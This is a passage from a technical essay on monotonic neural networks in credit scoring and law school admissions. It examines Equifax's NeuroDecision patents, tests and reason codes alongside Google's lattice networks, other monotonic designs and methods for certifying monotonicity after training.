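This makes the path rule more flexible for ReLU networks than a ban on negative weights. As *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* explains, the ban allows only convex curves, whereas the formula above has no negative path and gives a concave curve. For Equifax's S-shaped units, the two rules are equivalent. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of such a unit, and adjusting the constants, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a developer could rewrite any network without negative paths as one without negative weights. NeuroDecision therefore can't represent more functions than older monotonic networks with the same units, but it finds the weights differently.

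### Training with a penalty on paths

Turner, Jordan and Joshua (2020), in *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks*, an Equifax patent, add a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error:

quantity to minimize = prediction error + λ × penalty

The penalty approximates the size of the most negative path product. In the credit card example it is about 3, and training can reduce it by shrinking either weight on that path. The penalty uses a smooth approximation called LogSumExp because the exact minimum of many products has kinks that make training harder.

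The number λ sets the importance of the penalty. If λ is too high, the network predicts poorly, and if it is too low, some negative paths remain. The software starts with a random λ, trains the network and checks the result. If the prediction error is above a chosen threshold, the software lowers λ and trains again. If any path is still negative, it raises λ instead. It accepts the weights only when the error is low enough and no path is negative. Because training can settle on a mediocre solution, the developer may repeat the process from other random starting points and keep the best network.

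The patent also describes an optional penalty on the absolute size of the weights. The penalty makes the weights somewhat sparse by pushing small ones to exactly zero, but its main purpose is to simplify the network and speed up training.

NeuroDecision uses a soft constraint during training, but the finished network can still be guaranteed monotonic. Equifax's penalty applies to the weights rather than to slopes at particular examples, so if the finished network has no negative path, it is monotonic for every possible applicant. Checking this takes a few thousand multiplications for a network of the size above. A bank's validators could repeat the check themselves if Equifax gave them the weights.

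### Checking slopes on a sample

An earlier family of Equifax patents gives a weaker assurance. One patent in the family, *Optimizing neural networks for risk assessment* (Turner and McBurnett, 2021), goes back to the 2015 filing. In its procedure, the developer trains a network and then calculates the slope of the score with respect to each input for the consumers in a sample. If a slope has the wrong sign, the developer removes that input or changes the number of hidden units or layers, then trains and checks again. *Optimizing neural networks for generating analytical or predictive outputs* (Jordan, Turner and McBurnett, 2021) claims a similar procedure.

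The inventors point out that this process can always end, because a network with one unit in each hidden layer is monotonic in every input. But such a network ranks applicants exactly as a linear scorecard would, so a developer who ended up with one would no longer have a reason to use a network.

A sample can also miss a fault. If nobody in the sample uses more than half their credit limit, the slope in the credit card example is 2 for everyone, and the faulty network passes. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (McBurnett, Turner and colleagues), which Equifax presented at a 2021 conference, describes a stricter check that moves each input over its whole range for every consumer in the sample. This check would catch the fault, but it could still miss one that appears only with a combination of other inputs that nobody in the sample has, such as a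 very short credit history and a large mortgage.

Both methods are called NeuroDecision, but only the path rule gives a hard guarantee. Equifax's *Explainable AI in Practice*, a 2019 conference presentation on the third generation of the technology, uses the path rule, while the 2021 paper describes the check on sampled slopes. So a lender or supervisor would have to ask which method was used for a particular score.

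### Choosing directions and preparing the inputs

Someone has to choose the direction for each input before training. Equifax's developers first run an exploratory analysis to measure how each input is related to default in past data, then require the network to agree with the result. McBurnett and colleagues also appeal to "logic" and common sense to defend particular directions. The monotonicity is semantic only if someone compares each direction with the input's meaning. In the pneumonia data described earlier, a constraint copied from an exploratory analysis would have kept the dangerous rule about asthma and prevented training from correcting it.

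Some inputs have no single direction. In British data, Equifax found that the default rate was lowest among people who used around 10% of their credit card limit, and higher both for people who used less and for people who used more. The developers split this input into two:

- lower part = the smaller of utilisation and 10%
- upper part = the larger of utilisation and 10%

Someone who uses 4% of their limit has a lower part of 4% and an upper part of 10%. For someone who uses 60%, the values are 10% and 60%. The network must treat a rise in the lower part as good and a rise in the upper part as bad, so it can reproduce the U-shaped pattern while staying monotonic in both inputs.

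The lender's promise then becomes more complicated: higher utilisation never helps above 10% and never hurts below it. A person at 4% may lose points for using their card too little, so "utilisation too high" would be a false reason to give them. The model also uses the same turning point for everyone, even if the true one differs between, say, students and retired people.

Categories such as "private tenant", "living with parents" and "mortgage" raise another problem because they have no natural order. Equifax requires the order of their effects to be the same for all applicants. It first fits a logistic regression, the standard statistical model in credit scoring, to find the average order after allowing for the other inputs. In its example, four categories have estimated effects of −1.2, 0, 0.8 and 1.5. Equifax then replaces the category with three binary inputs, one for each step from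 one category to the next. All three are 0 for an applicant in the lowest category, and only the first two are 1 for an applicant in the third. In the regression, the steps add 1.2, 0.8 and 0.7. The network can vary the size of each step between applicants but cannot make any step negative.

This gives consistent explanations, but the order comes from a regression on past data, and Equifax says it need not match the order of the categories' raw default rates. A lender that told an applicant that living with parents counted against them could show that the network treats everyone this way, but it could not use the category's meaning to justify the direction, the way it could with missed payments.

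Missing data need similar decisions. A credit file may have no value for an input because the person has no accounts of that type, or because calculating a ratio would require dividing by zero. Equifax replaces some missing values with zero, and others with a number at which people usually default at the same rate as those with the missing value. For example, it uses the second method for the number of credit searches in the past 12 months when a file contains only other kinds of search, such as those connected with debt collection.

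The network remains monotonic in the number it receives, but that number may no longer describe the person. Someone with no credit searches could get the value that normally stands for several. If this lowered their score, the reason code "too many credit searches" would be wrong. The lender would need a separate code for the missing value.

### Reason codes from points below maximum

To produce reason codes, Equifax uses a common industry method called points below maximum. For each input, it finds the value that would give the highest score and calculates how many points the applicant loses by having a different one. It then reports the four or so inputs with the largest losses, in ranked order. In a logistic regression, the loss is the input's coefficient multiplied by the gap between the best value and the applicant's value.

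The calculation is harder for an unconstrained network because the best value could be anywhere in the input's range and could depend on the applicant's other data. Turner and colleagues say in their patent that searching for it for each of millions of consumers is not feasible when a bureau has to return scores on demand. In a monotonic network, the best value is always at one end of the range, and developers know which end before they see any applicant. Moving an input to its best value can never lower the score, so every input either loses the applicant points or has no effect, and an input that helped cannot be listed as a reason for a refusal.

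Monotonicity also makes the reasons safer to act on, because a partial improvement never makes the score worse. In the faulty credit card network, someone who uses 90% of their limit has a risk of 0.6, compared with zero for someone who uses none of it, so utilisation is a correct reason for their poor score. But if this person pays off enough debt to get down to 50%, their risk rises to 1.0. They would have to go below 30% to see any benefit.

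#### The ranking still depends on the method

Equifax has described two versions of the calculation. The 2021 patent by Turner and McBurnett includes a version that starts with an imaginary applicant who has the best value for every input, then replaces one value at a time with the real applicant's. The version in their 2019 paper starts with the real applicant and improves one input at a time. The two versions give the same answer in an additive model but may give different answers in a network.

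Suppose the maximum score is 850 and an applicant has three problems. Missed payments always lower the score by 30 points. High card utilisation alone lowers it by 20, as do many recent loan applications, but the two together lower it by 80 because they suggest that the person is running out of money. The applicant therefore loses 110 points and scores 740. The table shows how many of the lost points each method attributes to each problem.

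| Method | Missed payments | Card utilisation | Recent applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the best applicant and worsen one input | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Start from the real applicant and improve one input | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Shapley values, with the best applicant as reference | 30 | 40 | 40 |

The first method ranks missed payments first, and the other two rank them last. Only the Shapley values add up to 110. All the numbers have the right sign because the model is monotonic, but their order, which matters under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, depends on the method. The second method is the most informative for a person who wants to raise their score by fixing one thing.

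Equifax also chose to compare each applicant with a perfect applicant. McBurnett and colleagues argue that a defensible explanation must use only the individual consumer's data. American law does not require this, and Equifax's standard would rule out the comparisons with average applicants in the commentary to Regulation B.

#### Inputs that move together

Turner and McBurnett admit in their 2019 paper that the points-below-maximum method has a weakness even when the model is monotonic. The method changes one input and holds the rest fixed, but many inputs in credit files measure nearly the same thing. For example, a borrower cannot become 60 days late without first being 30 days late. If a model has several inputs for late payment, each may account for only a small loss of points, and an unrelated input, such as the age of the oldest account, may move to the top of the list of reasons.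 The lender then tells the applicant that their credit history is too short when the real problem is that they pay late.

To fix this, the researchers group related inputs using factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying factors behind many correlated measurements. The network still receives all the original inputs, but the reason codes refer to the groups. The researchers also apply the sign rule to each group as a whole. For every route through the hidden units, they multiply each input's path product by the strength of that input's link to the factor, add up the results for the group, and require the total to be zero or more. A single input can then affect the output in the wrong direction, as long as the others in its group outweigh it.

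This probably gives applicants more sensible reasons, and it lets developers keep useful inputs they would otherwise have to remove. But the lender loses the simplest guarantee of a monotonic network, that one more 60-day delinquency never improves a score if everything else stays fixed. Turner and McBurnett could fairly reply that everything else does not stay fixed in real life. Still, a validator who tests inputs one at a time would find exceptions, and the lender would have to explain the groups as well as the network.

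Both this paper and the 2021 comparison overstate the benefit to consumers when they state that someone who acts rationally on the reasons will "always" improve their score. Monotonicity guarantees only that the score will not fall when one input improves and the others stay the same. Someone who pays off a credit card and closes the account lowers their debt but also changes their number of open accounts and total credit limit, so their score could fall.

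### Comparisons with other explanations

McBurnett and colleagues compared NeuroDecision's reason codes with those from several alternatives, using research models that Equifax did not put into production. They trained a NeuroDecision network on a sample of US credit files to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 120 days behind on any loan within two years. They narrowed 538 possible inputs to 30, and the network had a Gini of 76.09. One alternative was a proxy, a simpler model that stands in for the network when a lender needs reasons. The researchers built a logistic regression with the same 30 inputs and compared its reasons with the network's.

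The network and the proxy gave different reason codes for 95% of consumers. For one person, the network's main reason was the number of debts in collection, while the proxy's was card utilisation, which was not among the network's top four. The proxy gave scores ranging from 348 to 563 to consumers whom the network scored at 400. In the proxy, one input also affected the score in the wrong direction, and two were not statistically significant.

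The result is a good argument against this proxy, but the 95% figure exaggerates how misleading it was. The researchers counted any difference in content or order, so two lists with the same four reasons would not match if the third and fourth were swapped. They describe a third consumer as receiving completely different reasons from the two models, but the network's list includes "30 Days Delinquency Occurrences" and the proxy's includes "Number of Accounts 30 Days Delinquent", which most people would read as the same reason.

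The proxy was also weak. The paper describes it as a model that uses the same variables to estimate the probability of default. A proxy trained to imitate the network's scores would probably have agreed with it more often. But a lender that takes its reasons from one model and its decision from another still needs evidence that the two agree for each applicant, and here they usually did not.

#### Networks without the constraint

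In a second comparison, the researchers trained a NeuroDecision network and an unconstrained network to predict serious delinquency on subprime car loans, using the same 56 inputs and a sample of 200,000 people. When they applied points below maximum to both, 99.79% of the unconstrained network's reason codes differed from NeuroDecision's in order or content.

That number shows that the networks differ, but not that the unconstrained network's reasons are false, since accurate explanations of different models should differ. Two graphs of how the predictions change for one consumer when one input changes are more useful evidence. In the first, a larger past-due amount raised the unconstrained network's credit score. McBurnett and colleagues attribute this to correlated inputs. Several inputs measured late payment, and the network apparently gave one of them the wrong sign to compensate for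 the others. In the second graph, the score rose and then fell as more months passed since the borrower had last paid an instalment loan as agreed, although the exploratory analysis implied that it should only fall.

The researchers then calculated Shapley values for both networks, using the best value of each input as the reference instead of the average score. If the maximum score is 850, the values for an applicant who scores 600 add up to −250, the whole shortfall. An average reference would usually give a mix of positive and negative values, which the researchers consider less useful for explaining a refusal.

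All the values were negative or zero for the consumer in the NeuroDecision example, as the mathematics guarantees, but they were positive for the consumer in the unconstrained example. For the second consumer, the most influential input was the share of instalment debt still outstanding, and owing 98% of it improved their score.

A third comparison used 45,000 customers of a European consumer lender. The unconstrained model was XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. It also counted a high loan payment relative to income in one customer's favor, when it should have counted against them. NeuroDecision used 30 inputs to XGBoost's 80 and was almost as accurate, with a Gini of 0.421 compared with 0.424, which makes it a good choice for a lender that has to explain its decisions.

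But NeuroDecision's explanation in this test was not easy to understand either. Its three most important reasons for one consumer were combinations of dwelling type with income, dwelling type with loan amount, and the person's age with the age of their oldest contract. The network may be monotonic in each of these, but the inputs themselves are hard to interpret, so a rejected applicant would have trouble working out what to do about any of them.

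In these examples, Shapley values correctly showed that a model rewarded debt, so none of this shows that they misdescribe unconstrained models. McBurnett and colleagues similarly conclude that the problem is how developers build the model, not how they explain it. However, they chose examples that illustrate the problem and did not report how many consumers would receive an illogical main reason. A regulator would need that number to judge how much harm the unconstrained models might do.

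### The British tests

Equifax's 2019 presentation compares NeuroDecision with two logistic regression scorecards that were already good enough for commercial use. One was for prime borrowers, who have good credit histories, and the other for subprime borrowers, who have poor ones. The data contained 88,000 prime and 61,000 subprime records. The table gives each model's Gini on its training data, on held-out records, and on an out-of-time sample. The NeuroDecision figures are for the version with regularisation, a penalty that discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its training data.

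| Model | Prime, training | Prime, held out | Prime, out of time | Subprime, training | Subprime, held out | Subprime, out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing scorecard | 56.90 | 56.20 | 55.80 | 33.30 | 31.50 | 32.86 |
| Unconstrained network | 59.50 | 55.15 | 55.40 | 36.27 | 30.41 | 31.05 |
| NeuroDecision | 57.36 | 56.38 | 56.49 | 34.91 | 34.19 | 30.45 |

On the out-of-time prime sample, NeuroDecision raised the Gini from 55.80 to 56.49. This corresponds to an AUC increase from 0.779 to about 0.782, so the network would correctly rank a defaulter as riskier than a good borrower in about three more pairs per thousand. On the out-of-time subprime sample, the Gini fell from 32.86 to 30.45, a loss more than three times as large as the prime gain. Equifax warns that the subprime out-of-time results "may be unreliable" but does not explain why. In its summary, Equifax emphasizes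 the held-out subprime records, on which the Gini rose by 8.5% in relative terms.

If the out-of-time subprime result is unreliable, it is weak evidence against NeuroDecision, but then there is also no good evidence that the network's advantage on subprime borrowers lasts. The held-out records do not come from a later period, so they do not test whether it lasts.

The new models also had more inputs than the old scorecards. The scorecards used 19 for prime borrowers and 13 for subprime, and the new models used 46 and 48. Some or all of the prime gain could have come from the additional information. Equifax did not report a logistic regression with the larger set of inputs, which would have separated the effect of the inputs from that of the model type. The larger set also makes refusals harder to explain, because the subprime network has nearly four times as many possible reasons for a refusal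 as the scorecard it would replace.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement over the unconstrained network comes from monotonicity. On the held-out prime records, a NeuroDecision network without regularisation scored 55.17, almost the same as the unconstrained network's 55.15. Adding regularisation raised the score to 56.38, so the improvement there seems to come from regularisation rather than the constraint. On the out-of-time prime sample, however, the NeuroDecision network scored 56.43 even without regularisation, a full point above the unconstrained network. Monotonicity may therefore help a model perform better when conditions change, as Equifax argues, but this is one result from one group of borrowers.

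McBurnett and colleagues later wrote that unconstrained networks had done worse than NeuroDecision in "every out-of-time assessment we have ever conducted". The British subprime test contradicts this, because the unconstrained network scored 31.05 and NeuroDecision scored 30.45. Equifax may have excluded the result because it considered the sample unreliable, but the claim includes no such exception.

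### The Spanish sandbox

Spain's regulatory sandbox lets financial firms test new technology on real data while a public authority watches. Equifax entered its first round in 2021 with data from Banco Sabadell, one of the country's five largest banks, and the Bank of Spain as supervisor. Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes a six-month project that ended in March 2022. The company used three years of data on pre-approved consumer loans to predict default within 12 months. It compared several methods with logistic regression on an out-of-time sample:

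| Model | Improvement over logistic regression |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.5% |
| XGBoost with monotonic constraints | 2.6% |
| NeuroDecision | 2.0% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 1.9% |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1.3% |

Equifax does not say which measure these percentages refer to. If they are relative changes in the Gini, a 2.0% improvement on a Gini of 60 would be 1.2 points. The company calls the gains limited and smaller than in other projects. It explains that the logistic regression was already very good and that the most important inputs had a nearly linear relationship with default, so a network could add little.

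The constraint reduced XGBoost's improvement by 0.9 percentage points but did not reduce the neural network's. These differences are small, and Equifax gives no margins of error, so the ranking could change with another sample. Still, the test suggests that a monotonic model can do slightly better than logistic regression. It gives no reason to prefer Equifax's product, NeuroDecision, because monotonic XGBoost did better and, as Equifax notes, is open source.

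Equifax also reports that NeuroDecision reduced the refusal rate by 25% while keeping risk within the bank's limits. A bank that had been refusing 20% of applicants, for example, would refuse 15%. The 25% figure comes from a simulation, not from loans Sabadell made using the network. The data also covered customers to whom the bank had already decided to offer credit, so the result may not apply to applicants without that history.

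The Spanish project's results on explanations matched what Equifax had found elsewhere. Some unconstrained models raised a customer's score when the number of days in default increased, but the monotonic models never did. Equifax stated afterward that, in this and several other projects with real data, NeuroDecision and other monotonic models "always" predict better than logistic regression. Its own British subprime test is again an exception, at least on the out-of-time sample.

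The Bank of Spain wrote its own assessment of NeuroDecision in a 2022 conclusions document, which is listed in the bibliography of its *El sandbox español y otros instrumentos para promover la innovación financiera* (2023). Under a 2020 law, the bank drafts such a document for each completed sandbox project, as its *Controlled testing space (sandbox)* explains. Equifax quotes the NeuroDecision document's conclusion that machine learning with monotonic constraints "can represent an advantage for financial entities" because it gives them alternatives to logistic models with a comparable framework for explanation.

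That favourable judgement from a supervisor is the most independent support NeuroDecision has, but it applies to monotonic machine learning in general. In the quoted passage, the supervisor does not approve Equifax's product, recommend that banks use it, or say that giving customers NeuroDecision's reason codes would satisfy the law.

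## Google's lattice networks and other networks monotonic by construction

Equifax allows a network to violate monotonicity during training and penalizes the violations until none remain. Researchers at Google instead build networks from parts that are easy to keep monotonic, and their software restores monotonicity after every training step. Their best-known example is law school admissions, where higher grades or a higher test score should never count against an applicant.

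### Penalties for better grades

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) trained several models to predict whether a law student would pass the bar exam. The two inputs were the student's undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. An unconstrained neural network sometimes rated the weaker student higher. At an LSAT score of 15, it rated a GPA of 2.7 above 3.5, and at a GPA of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above 15. A model made of many small decision trees had the same problem.

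The network had 19,064 training examples for its two inputs, but very few had LSAT scores near 10 or 15, since the average was about 37. The data also covered only people who had got into law school. A school that used the model for admissions would also apply it to weaker candidates, for whom it was least reliable. Wang and Gupta add that even clean data can mislead a model. If one large university gave every student a 2.7, a GPA of 2.7 would mostly indicate that a student had gone there.

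They then trained an additive model that could not penalize a higher GPA or LSAT score. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for both the neural network and the same additive model without constraints. Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly everyone passes. In the validation set of the TensorFlow tutorial *Shape Constraints for Ethics with Tensorflow Lattice*, which repeats the experiment with Google's machine learning software, 2,203 of 2,328 students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 94.6% of the time. The tutorial's tree model identified only four of the 125 students who failed. Accuracy figures like these can hide both a loss in predictive quality caused by a constraint and the faults the constraint removes.

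A constraint can also lower measured accuracy by making a model fairer. In another of Wang and Gupta's examples, a model learns to score résumés from past ratings that discriminated against older candidates, so it penalizes long experience. A monotonicity constraint prevents this penalty. But if the test data contain the same discrimination, the fairer model will appear less accurate.

### Calibrators and lattices

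Wang and Gupta built their additive model from calibrators, which are curves made of straight segments, each for one input. The developer chooses some values of the input, called keypoints, and training sets the curve's height at each of them. The curve never falls as long as its height at each keypoint is no lower than at the one before. If a training step breaks this order, the software makes the smallest correction to the heights that restores it. For example, heights of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8.

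In a sum of calibrators, the value of a good test score cannot depend on the applicant's grades. A lattice removes this restriction. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, describe it as a table that stores the model's output for every combination of extreme input values and blends those outputs for everyone in between. Here is an invented lattice for law school applicants:

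| | Low test score | High test score |
|---|---|---|
| Low grades | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| High grades | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let g stand for grades and t for the test score, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The output is

f(g, t) = 0.1(1 − g)(1 − t) + 0.4g(1 − t) + 0.3(1 − g)t + 0.9gt

At the centre, where g and t are both 0.5, each corner has a weight of one quarter, so the output is 1.7 ÷ 4 = 0.425.

To check that a higher test score never hurts, a reviewer compares the corners that differ only in the test score: 0.3 is above 0.1, and 0.9 is above 0.4. For grades, 0.4 is above 0.1 and 0.9 is above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues prove that these comparisons are both necessary and sufficient. The slope with respect to the test score shows why:

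slope = (0.3 − 0.1)(1 − g) + (0.9 − 0.4)g

This is a weighted average of the two differences, so it cannot be negative unless one of them is. If one difference is negative, the output decreases along the corresponding edge of the lattice.

Suppose that training had set the last corner to 0.35 instead of 0.9. Grades still pass the check, because 0.35 is above 0.3. The test score fails it, because 0.35 is below 0.4. The slope becomes 0.2 − 0.25g, which is negative when g is above 0.8:

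| Grades (g) | Output with lowest test score | Output with highest test score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.325 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Only applicants in the top fifth of the grade scale are worse off for doing better on the test. Checking a sample could miss this fault, as with Equifax's sampled slopes, but comparing the corners always finds it.

A lattice is also easy to read, because every stored number is the output for a kind of applicant that a reviewer can picture. A law school could ask its admissions staff whether someone with top grades and a poor test score should get an output of 0.4. Developers can give missing values their own place in the table, and require that an applicant with a missing test score is never rated higher than one with the highest score or lower than one with the lowest.

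The main drawback of a lattice is its size. Each additional input doubles the number of corners, so a lattice with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners and needs 524,288 comparisons if every input is monotonic. A lattice with 30 inputs would have more than a billion corners. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* makes this objection and calls lattices structurally rigid. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, an article about Google's free lattice software, Narayan and Zhao acknowledge the size problem and recommend dividing the inputs among many small lattices. They consider rigidity less of a problem, because developers can add keypoints to make the curves more flexible, and a monotonic curve with many keypoints has fewer ways to fit noise than an unconstrained one.

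### Deep lattice networks

*Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) combines these parts into networks with many layers. Some layers consist of calibrators and some of small lattices. Others compute weighted sums, with non-negative weights on the constrained inputs and unrestricted weights on the rest. If a lattice has any constrained input, the next layer must treat the lattice's output as constrained too, so a rise in a constrained input can never become a fall at a later layer. The developer can leave other inputs free to raise or lower the output.

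Seungil You and colleagues tested a six-layer network on census data, predicting whether a person earned at least $50,000. It was right 86.08% of the time, compared with 85.87% for an earlier method based on a single layer of lattices. In a second test, they trained models on American data to classify what users of an internet service wanted, then tested them on data from 20 other countries. The six-layer network scored 72.48% and the earlier method 72.01%. These gains are small, and the tests don't show how much monotonicity constraints reduce accuracy, because every model had the same ones.

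The census network had 40,549 parameters, while the earlier method used 3,360. It contained 70 lattices with five inputs each, and each of those inputs was a mixture of the original ones. Because a lattice corner no longer corresponds to a recognizable person, a reviewer can't read the model the way they could read the law school table. They can still check that it is monotonic by making at most 80 comparisons per lattice, or 5,600 for all 70, and checking the signs of the weights and the order of the keypoints.

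*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) reports that companies have used lattice models in production ranking systems. Researchers still build on deep lattice networks. For example, *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses them for forecasting.

### Non-negative weights

An older method, from the early 1990s, keeps the ordinary network design but forbids negative weights. It has the drawback described earlier that a network with ReLU units can produce only convex functions. The graph of ReLU bends upward, and functions with this shape keep it when they are added together, multiplied by positive numbers, or passed through ReLU again, so a downward bend would require a negative weight.

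A ReLU network without negative weights computes a convex function, so its output halfway between two points is never higher than the average of its outputs at those points. In the law school lattice, an applicant with top grades and the lowest test score gets 0.4, and one with the lowest grades and a top test score gets 0.3. The applicant halfway between them gets 0.425. A ReLU network without negative weights that gave the first two applicants the same scores could give the third at most 0.35, so it could not give extra credit for being fairly good at both.

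Developers have usually avoided this by using S-shaped activation functions, which bend both ways. But these are nearly flat at both ends, so training can slow down or stall. Sartor and colleagues point out that they also limit the network's output, which prevents it from continuing a trend beyond the data.

*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that a network monotonic by construction needs only four layers to approximate any continuous monotonic function if each unit switches between off and on. But the network may have to be much larger than an unconstrained one. The paper gives a formula for a number of units that is always enough. For a function with slopes of at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, that number is 800 for two inputs and about 12 quadrillion for ten. A practical network must have far fewer units, so the proof that a suitable network exists is little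 evidence that a lender could build one.

#### Removing the convexity limit

Sartor and colleagues keep ReLU without restricting the network to convex functions. They leave the weights free and use the sign of each weight to choose which version of the unit it multiplies. A positive weight multiplies ReLU(x), which never falls as x rises. A negative weight multiplies ReLU(−x), which never rises as x rises, so the product never falls. The network is therefore monotonic with any weights, and training needs no step to correct them.

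The toy network from the first section had the formula risk = ReLU(m) − 1.5 × ReLU(m − 2), where m is the number of missed payments, and its risk fell after the second one. Under the new rule, the negative weight multiplies the reversed unit:

risk = ReLU(m) − 1.5 × ReLU(2 − m)

For zero to four missed payments, the risk is now −3, −0.5, 2, 3 and 4. The first two missed payments add 2.5 each and the next two add 1 each. A lender may well want this pattern, but a ReLU network without negative weights cannot produce it.

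Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers of this kind can approximate any monotonic function. They also prove that a four-layer ReLU network can do so if it has no positive weights, but not if it has no negative weights. With an even number of layers, the sign reversals cancel out, so the network is still monotonic, but the reversals allow its function to curve upward in some places and downward in others.

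### Results on standard datasets

Sartor and colleagues compared their design with other monotonic models on several public datasets. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. It has 13 inputs, four of them monotonic. The heart disease data have 13 inputs, two of them monotonic, and the loan default data have 28, five of them monotonic. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

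| Model | COMPAS | Heart disease | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 68.5 | not reported | 63.7 |
| Network certified after training | 68.8 | not reported | 65.2 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 | 86 | 65.1 |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped units | 69.3 | 89 | 65.2 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5 | 94 | 65.4 |

On loans, the new design beats the old one with S-shaped units by 0.2 percentage points. A lender could reasonably ignore that difference and choose whichever network is easiest to explain and check. The gain on heart disease is larger, at five points, but the commonly used version of that dataset has only about 300 patients, so the gain may represent very few people. Deep lattice networks did worse on all three tasks than the other two neural networks with built-in monotonicity.

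*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes a network that has a curve on each connection instead of a single weight, so people can plot what every connection does. It is monotonic for all parameter values and roughly matches the best earlier designs on a standard benchmark.

Every model in the table is monotonic, so the table cannot show how the constraint affects accuracy. Wang and Gupta compared models with and without the constraint, using data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers. Only 122 of the training examples were for people at least three months behind on their payments. An unconstrained additive model rated customers who were five or six months behind as safer than those who were two or three months behind. The constraint removed this fault. With two inputs, test accuracy rose from 81.55% without the constraint to 81.60% with it.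 With all 24 inputs, six of them constrained, it fell from 82.02% to 80.86%.

Wang and Gupta attribute the fall to chance, because accuracy on the training data hardly changed. They may be right, but the fall amounts to about 70 of some 6,000 test customers, and they split the data at random only once. Repeating the test with other splits would have shown whether the loss was real.

### Proving monotonicity after training

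Developers can also train a network without restricting its weights and then try to prove that it is monotonic. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a way to do this for ReLU networks. For any one applicant, each ReLU unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is a linear formula whose slopes are easy to calculate. The network is monotonic if no pattern that can occur has a slope with the wrong sign. Fifty units have about a quadrillion possible patterns, so the method uses mixed-integer programming, an optimization technique that can rule out many patterns at once.

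To make the search easier, the method divides a deep network into blocks of two layers and checks each block separately. If every block is monotonic, the whole network is too, but a network can also be monotonic when its blocks are not. For example, if the first block reverses the direction of an input and the second reverses it back, both blocks fail the check although the network is monotonic. A developer who relies on the check may therefore reject a network that meets the requirement.

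Exact checking avoids that mistake but is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Wurm published a new proof of this in September 2026. The "co-NP" part means that once someone has found a fault, anyone can easily confirm it by running the network on two applicants who differ in one input. Nobody knows a similarly short way to prove that a network has no fault that would work for every faultless network.

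"Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. To show this, Wurm starts with a logical formula and builds a network, ĝ(z), that outputs zero for every input if nothing can make the formula true. If something can, the network outputs 1 for at least one input. Wurm then adds an input t between 0 and 1:

output = ReLU(ĝ(z) − t)

If ĝ is always zero, the output is always zero, so raising t never lowers it. If ĝ(z) is 1 for some z, raising t from 0 to 1 at that z lowers the output from 1 to 0. A fast way to check whether such networks are monotonic in t would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any logical formula of this kind can be true, which is well known to be a hard problem.

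This result is about the worst case, and many real scoring networks may be easy to check. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is as hard as checking certain other properties, such as whether the output stays within given limits, so existing software for those properties can be adapted. For networks with S-shaped units, Wurm places the problem in a class that is probably harder still. Wurm considers it reasonable for developers to avoid the difficulty by using designs that are monotonic by construction, or by searching for and repairing violations during training.

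### MonoNet and hidden features

A network can be monotonic by construction and still penalize better grades if the constraint applies only to its later layers. *MonoNet* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2019) left the first layers unconstrained and required monotonicity only from a chosen hidden layer to the output. The early layers could combine the raw inputs into any features that helped the prediction, and increasing any one of those features could then move the output in only one direction.

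Suppose a hidden feature is h = ReLU(g) − 2 × ReLU(g − 0.5), where g again stands for grades, and the output is 3h. The output always rises with h, but h rises from 0 to 0.5 as grades improve from the bottom to the middle of the scale, then falls back to 0 at the top. An applicant with perfect grades therefore gets the same score as one with the worst grades.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez acknowledge that people cannot directly interpret their model, MonoNet, in terms of its inputs. They also point out that it can approximate any function that an ordinary network with the same early layers can. The last layer of an ordinary network is already monotonic in the features it receives, so MonoNet's constraint need not rule out any behaviour and gives no assurance that the model follows a rule such as "higher grades never hurt".

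To find out what the hidden features meant, the researchers ranked the training examples by each feature and compared the top and bottom of the list. In a model that predicted income, one feature separated women who had never married from married men, and the model gave the married men a higher chance of earning more than $50,000. This is useful, but like other post-hoc explanations, it may be incomplete. The model was more accurate than a decision tree on the income data (84.29% versus 82.16%) but less accurate on mammogram data (71.65% versus 76.29%).

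Some of the designs that Narayan and Zhao describe combine lattices with ordinary network blocks. In these designs, the monotonicity guarantee covers only the inputs for which every path to the output is monotonic. A reviewer should ask for a list of these inputs, since "monotonic network" may describe only the last few layers.

### What the guarantee covers

When the constraint does reach the raw inputs, a reviewer can be told something that is true of every possible applicant. Narayan and Zhao point out that a law school could say, before training begins, "The learned function never penalizes higher GPA and higher LSAT scores." That statement will stay true if the applicants change, but the school would have to measure accuracy again.

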